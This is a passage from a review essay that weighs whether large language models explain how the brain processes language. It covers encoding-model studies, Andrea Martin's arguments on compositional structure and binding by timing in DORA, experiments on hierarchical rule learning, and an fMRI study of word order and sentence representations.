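The comparison with statistics has two weaknesses, however. Coopmans and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the previous 30 tokens as context, and surprisal values from a newer model with more context might explain some of the effect attributed to syntax. More importantly, both studies compared syntax with surprisal and entropy, which are only two numbers per word, while an LLM's internal activity consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers per word. Weissbart and Martin acknowledge that networks like GPT-2 could encode structure in that activity. The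 studies are therefore good evidence that word predictability isn't enough to account for brain activity, but not that syntactic trees contain something an LLM's internal activity lacks.

### Signs of prediction in systems that cannot predict

Surprisal is usually compared with what the brain does after a word begins. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for prediction before the word begins. They could predict listeners' brain activity up to two seconds before a word was heard, using the word's vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The effect was stronger for predictable words, and they concluded that the brain, like an LLM, constantly predicts the next word.

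Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) question this conclusion in their *eLife* reanalysis, *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced both effects in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Before a word began, its vector predicted brain activity better for predictable words than for unpredictable ones, by 17%, 25% and 46% in the three listeners. Even random vectors, which identify a word but contain no information about its meaning, predicted brain activity before the word began.

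Then they replaced the brain recordings with two things that can't predict anything: the sequence of word vectors itself, including vectors that ignore context, and the sound of the recorded speech. Both effects appeared again. The vector for an upcoming word "predicted" the sound that came before it, and did so better when the word was predictable.

This happens because neighbouring words are correlated. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to infer that the listener was probably hearing "Sherlock" a moment earlier. This works even if the brain responds only to "Sherlock" and does not predict "Holmes".

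Schönmann and colleagues tried two corrections. They removed word pairs that occurred more than once, and they subtracted from each word's vector whatever the previous word's vector could predict. Neither correction removed the effects in the sound, because the correlations are in the language itself and the regression can learn them again from the recording. Schönmann and colleagues found the same problem in the stories that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

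A second dataset, with 27 listeners, supports their explanation. It used computer-generated speech with less natural sound patterns, and the advantage for predictable words was missing from the sound and mostly missing from the brain recordings. The study does not rule out that the brain predicts words, and Schönmann and colleagues accept that there is other evidence that it does. They suggest using the score from the stimulus as a baseline and counting only brain activity that exceeds it as a sign of prediction. In the accompanying commentary, *Language Models*, Antonello recommends adding experiments that test causes directly.

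The same problem may affect a finding from Martin's group. Weissbart and Martin found that entropy and the number of phrases a word completes helped to predict delta-band activity before the word began, and suggested that listeners anticipate the structure. But words that complete phrases tend to follow particular kinds of words, so correlations between neighbouring words might also produce this result. Running the same analysis on the sound of the stories instead of the brain recordings would help to show whether they do.

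### Encoding models that carry over to new languages

A correlation between neighbouring words in one language is a much less plausible explanation for a result published in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues had presented an earlier version, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (2025), at a conference. They used 20 multilingual networks, which represent sentences from many languages using the same features, and fMRI scans of people listening to passages in their native languages.

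The researchers first fitted encoding models to all but one of 12 languages, then used them without refitting to predict brain responses to the language left out. The predictions were better than chance, even when that language belonged to a different family from those used for fitting. They then predicted the responses of speakers of nine further languages, using models fitted to the first 12 languages or to older English data. The models transferred even though some of the English participants had read isolated sentences instead of listening to stories. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) describes a similar transfer, for example from an English listener to the average response of Chinese listeners.

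De Varda and colleagues think the languages share meaning rather than form. Word length and frequency did not explain the transfer, and they found no evidence that it depended on similarities in grammar or sound. Transfer worked best with networks that give translations of the same sentence similar features. Within a single language, networks that predicted the next word better also fitted the brain better. In *Open reviews*, Nastase notes that this relationship did not appear across languages, though he worries that differences in how the team trained and tested the two kinds of model may be partly responsible.

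Nastase found the results compelling overall, but his comments on the 2025 preprint affect what we can conclude about mechanism. The team averaged activity across the whole language network and across participants into a single time course, so the analysis can't show whether different areas do different jobs. They also located the network with an English task, which may have favoured brain areas that respond to what languages have in common. They left out participants whose responses didn't correlate with those of others listening to the same language. The team may have addressed some of these points before publication.

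The transfer is still better evidence than another high score in English would be. A system that had learned only the surface statistics of English would not be expected to fit the brain activity of people listening to another language, so the result makes that explanation much less likely. It does little to rule out the possibility that LLMs arrive at similar meanings through a different process. Veerakone (2026) therefore overstates the result in MIT's announcement of the study, *Many languages, one common neural code*, by writing that LLMs "interpret language much like the human brain".

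Nastase sees a further puzzle, because Fedorenko, the study's senior author, has argued that the language network combines words into larger meanings, and languages differ a good deal in how they do that. Nastase suggests that multilingual networks may discard most language-specific information by their middle layers and keep a general representation of meaning, which then matches part of the brain's activity. In that case the encoding model would capture what Korean and English listeners understand, but not how they reach that understanding from sentences that put the verb in different places.

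## Whether language needs compositional structure that language models lack

Korean and English speakers can describe the same event with the verb in different places because each group knows how the words of its own language fit together. The meaning of an expression depends on its parts and on how the speaker combines them, a property called compositionality. Martin draws on compositionality to argue against treating LLMs as explanations of human language. Three claims about it are easy to confuse. The first is that using language requires compositional representations, and the second is that LLMs lack them. The third is that even if LLMs have them, someone still has to explain how they arise and whether brains do the same thing.

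Someone can believe that LLMs have compositional structure and still agree with Martin that an explanation is needed, so evidence of such structure counts against only part of her position.

### Why a string of words is not enough

At MIT in 2021, Martin used the phrase "complex structure and meaning" as an example. It can mean that only the structure is complex or that the meaning is complex too, depending on whether "complex" applies to "structure" or to "structure and meaning". The words, their order and the surprisal of each word are the same in both readings, so a listener who notices the ambiguity must be representing something beyond the string of words. A tree diagram would capture the difference, but so would two separate facts, that the structure is complex and that the meaning is complex.

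Martin said on Brain Inspired that language is algebraic as well as statistical, meaning roughly that it has variables. Just as x + 3 works for any number x, "the X bit the Y" works for nearly any two nouns. Variables explain how a listener can understand Martin's phrase about the marmoset and the toothbrush, since each new word fits a familiar pattern.

Martin thinks that a language's rules show up in its statistics but can't be worked out from the statistics alone. One of her reasons is that anyone who counts things must already know what to count. This argument was stronger when researchers chose a model's features by hand than it is for LLMs, which start with tokens and develop their own features during training.

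Using a variable requires binding, which means assigning a particular item to a role while keeping the two separable. If a network represented "the dog bit the man" by switching on units for "dog", "man", "biter" and "bitten", it would switch on the same four units for "the man bit the dog", so its representation wouldn't show who bit whom. Adding a separate unit for each pairing, such as "dog as biter", solves this, but 1,000 nouns and 8 roles would then need 8,000 units instead of 1,008. The network also wouldn't automatically apply what it learns about the dog as biter to the dog as bitten. Martin suspects that the brain uses some combined units of this kind alongside a more flexible method.

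### Binding by timing

The flexible method Martin favours comes from DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a neural network that her collaborator Alex Doumas built to model how children learn to reason about relations. DORA uses the timing of its units' firing to bind each role to its filler. For "the dog bit the man", the units for the biter role fire, followed immediately by those for "dog". Inhibition then silences both sets, and the units for the bitten role fire, followed by those for "man". For "the man bit the dog", the same units fire in a different order. Because the same units represent "dog" in both sentences, whatever DORA has learned about dogs applies in either role.

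Doumas's network, DORA, also learns its roles from examples, whereas the designers of an earlier network, LISA, had to supply them. Martin told Brain Inspired that DORA could play the video game Pong after training on Breakout because it had learned relations that the two games share.

Martin and Doumas applied DORA to language in 2017, in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, to explain brain rhythms that Ding and colleagues had reported the year before. Ding's team played people one syllable every quarter of a second, or slightly more slowly in English. Every two syllables formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, as in "dry fur rubs skin". Nothing in the sound marked the phrases or sentences, yet the listeners' brain activity had peaks at one and two cycles per second as well as at four.

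Martin and Doumas gave such sentences to DORA and to a recurrent neural network, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. Both reached the same standard at predicting the next word, but only DORA produced the slower rhythms. In DORA, a unit for a phrase stays active while the units for its words take turns, so at four words a second the phrase unit switches on and off twice a second.

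Martin fairly called this a "proof of concept", since the rhythms follow almost directly from having units for phrases and sentences. They are therefore weak evidence that the brain binds words by timing. *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* offers a rival explanation based on individual words. In the English example, every second word is a noun and every fourth is a verb, and the next sentence, "fat rat sensed fear", repeats the pattern. A system that only responds differently to nouns and verbs could produce both rhythms without building a phrase.

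Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, call this conflict between rival explanations an "inferential impasse". LLMs have since made the contrast with DORA less striking. Fang (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, looked for similar rhythms inside LLMs and identified individual units that encode syntactic structure in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and other models. The LLMs processed different levels of syntax in similar layers, while the brain processed them in distinct regions.

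In 2020 Martin proposed a broader architecture for how a brain might build such structures. A listener's knowledge of language forms an internal model, and incoming speech provides cues to it. The brain uses these cues to infer syllables, then words, then phrases. It does this by turning the responses of groups of neurons up or down (gain modulation) and by inhibiting some groups so that others fire in the right order, much as in DORA. The activity of all these neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a space, and a sentence as a path through that space. Martin hopes such a path can carry both structure and statistics.

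This is still a conceptual model. Its clearest prediction is that brain areas will synchronise more when a listener builds more structure, and Martin's group has reported more synchrony for sentences than for phrases of the same length. But other mechanisms could also explain this result, and she told Brain Inspired that recordings from people lack the resolution to test hers at the level of neural populations. Murphy (2020), in *Commentary: A Compositional Neural Architecture for Language*, argues that current knowledge of gain modulation does not support giving it a central role in language. Martin has also worried about whether a finite neural space can accommodate a language with infinitely many possible sentences, and said in 2023 that she and her colleagues had not yet tried to prove that it can.

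Neither DORA nor the 2020 architecture has been shown to understand ordinary language. Martin told the MIT audience that she wouldn't yet call DORA's structures "exactly linguistic". They are precursors of linguistic structures, with roles and fillers but not the full grammar of a language.

Martin accepts that linguists can describe syntax and semantics separately, but she is no longer convinced that the brain separates them. She expects the brain to represent structure in an unfamiliar format. If it does, an LLM might too, so the lack of anything like a tree diagram inside an LLM doesn't show that it has no compositional structure.

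### Can a network learn structure from strings?

In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong call LLMs "useless for linguistics" because LLMs are probabilistic models of strings of words. They trace the approach back to 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They argue that the human mind instead builds hierarchical structures recursively, by applying an operation to its own results. Martin also emphasises structure, but she considers statistics essential to language and thinks that neural networks can represent symbols, as in her example, DORA.

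Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this kind of objection the "String Statistics Strawman". The objection is that LLMs cannot model language because language is a system of structures, while LLMs learn statistics from strings, which are not enough to describe it. But what a system learns from does not limit what it can represent. Children, for example, learn from sound waves, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds.

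Probability doesn't rule out hierarchy either. A grammar can give a noun phrase a 10% chance of containing a relative clause, and that clause can contain another noun phrase, which may have a relative clause of its own. Such a grammar is probabilistic, hierarchical and recursive. Futrell and Mahowald are therefore right that the argument from training data fails, though this doesn't show that LLMs have learned such a grammar.

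Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that LLMs can learn "impossible" languages, such as ones with rules based on counting words, as easily as real ones. They cite work in which LLMs did equally well on English and on English written backwards. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in a 2024 study they co-wrote, every impossible variant tested was harder for models to learn than English. They add that in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, responded differently to the impossible rules. If both descriptions are right, equal success at learning a language doesn't show that the underlying mechanism is the same. Martin makes much the same point about LLMs.

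Experiments on forming questions test more directly whether a network learns structure. To turn "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, you move "does" to the front. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary verb gives this result, and so does a hierarchical rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary. But for "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives "does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

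In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks on simple English sentences and questions, but withheld the questions that distinguish a hierarchical rule from a linear one. They checked which auxiliary each network put first in the withheld questions. Of six network designs, only one strongly preferred the hierarchical rule, and several nearly always followed the linear one. Futrell and Mahowald say only that the networks learned a linear shortcut, omitting the design that preferred the hierarchical rule. Adding subject-verb agreement to the training sentences made all six designs more likely to choose the right auxiliary.

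Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the training task matters a great deal. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on a later dataset of the same kind. They trained some only to produce the question from the statement, as McCoy and colleagues had done, and others to predict every word of both, as a language model does. The networks trained as language models put the right auxiliary first in about 75% of the withheld questions on average, and some runs reached 100%. A network that always followed the linear rule would have scored zero.

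Ahuja and colleagues also switched off selected attention heads in the networks, leaving every weight unchanged. Attention heads are the components that let the representation of one word draw on those of others. One partly trained network got 30% of the withheld questions right before any heads were switched off. With one set of heads off, it got 100% right. With a different set off, it got none right but still answered the familiar kinds of questions perfectly, as the linear rule would. The researchers used 100 of the withheld questions to find these sets, but the same search in untrained networks found neither kind of set. So the partly trained network contained the means to follow both rules, which nobody could have known from its 30% score.

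These networks had about 18 million weights and learned from artificial sentences, so they show what a network can learn by predicting words, but we can't infer from them what a commercial LLM has learned. Futrell and Mahowald cite other studies that found hierarchical structure in larger models, including representations that carry over between languages. They concede that the models sometimes group words wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

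Current LLMs routinely handle new sentences. Futrell and Mahowald gave Claude Opus 4.6 a test sentence from a critic of LLMs, "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts", in which "glart" means both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. The model produced the answer the critic had wanted, with the caveat that the answer depends on whether the verb works like "please" or like "like".

In 2021 Martin said that language models get language wrong because they represent it as "a sequence of associations". The evidence no longer supports the claim that they represent it this way. If "association" were broadened to cover everything a network learns from text, it would include hierarchical rules, and calling LLMs associative would no longer show that they lack structure. Martin allowed that "extra machinery" might supply what the models lack, and training seems able to produce some of it.

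Her 2023 answers hold up better. When the host of Brain Inspired mentioned researchers finding symbol-like representations in LLMs, Martin asked how the symbols got there, whether they would always take the same form, and how much they depended on text written by people who already have symbols. She also doubted that researchers would agree on what counts as a symbol or know when they had tested enough. She preferred to build the ingredients of structure into a network, because then she would have a theory of what caused the structure.

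Ahuja and colleagues partly explain how structure arises. They compared hierarchical and linear grammars by how well each fitted the training sentences and how simple it was. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar was better overall, and failed to learn it in a case where the linear grammar was better. The researchers also trained networks with only one attention head per layer. These networks got about 70% of the withheld questions right, but the researchers searched them for both rules and found neither. They left open how those networks work.

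### Who did what to whom

Whether brains and LLMs represent structure in the same way is a separate question, and ordinary encoding scores are a poor way to answer it. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024), Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues altered the sentences they gave to language models and found that the models' similarity to brain activity depended mainly on the meanings of the words.

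Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, tried to separate word meaning from sentence structure. They wrote six sets of 18 sentences, using mostly the same words within each set. One set included both "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all 108 sentences in an fMRI scanner, usually four times each. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity patterns were, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in various computer models.

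One model averaged the word vectors and ignored word order. Five transformers each represented the whole sentence as a single vector. A third approach represented each sentence as a graph of concepts and relations. A hybrid model kept separate word vectors for eight roles, such as the agent who acts and the patient who is acted on.

Across all 5,778 pairs, the transformers did no better than the average of the words. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs whose sentences come from the same set, where differences in vocabulary help least. The brain results come from the language network, and 502 other people rated online how similar the sentences were in meaning.

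| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative correlation means that pairs a model treated as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers' correlations were negative because they gave high similarity to sentences that shared words but swapped roles. The transformers differed clearly from the hybrid model (p < 0.0001), as the researchers had predicted before the study. The researchers conclude that LLMs can use language as people do without representing it the same way, which is also Martin's view.

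Fodor and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show LLMs fail to keep track of who did what to whom. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than those of any model in the table. The hybrid model, which best matched the brain, also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles.

Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports that Fodor wanted to find out whether LLMs truly understand language or are more like "sophisticated artificial parrots". The experiment can't answer that, because it compares patterns of similarity rather than testing understanding. It is also unclear how well the brain measure reflects meaning. People's ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity for the 918 pairs. Fodor and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that differences between the two tasks may partly explain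 it. Long sentences also produced similar activity whatever they meant, although the main results held after the researchers controlled for this.

The choice of transformers also limits the result. The five in the table are mostly older models that turn a sentence into one vector, and none is a current chatbot. Fodor and colleagues also tested each layer of Llama 3, a more recent model, and most layers again had negative correlations. But they averaged its vectors over all the words in a sentence, and Llama 3 doesn't use that average to generate text. It would be fairer to first find the activity an LLM uses to answer who brought whom to the equipment, and then compare that with the brain.
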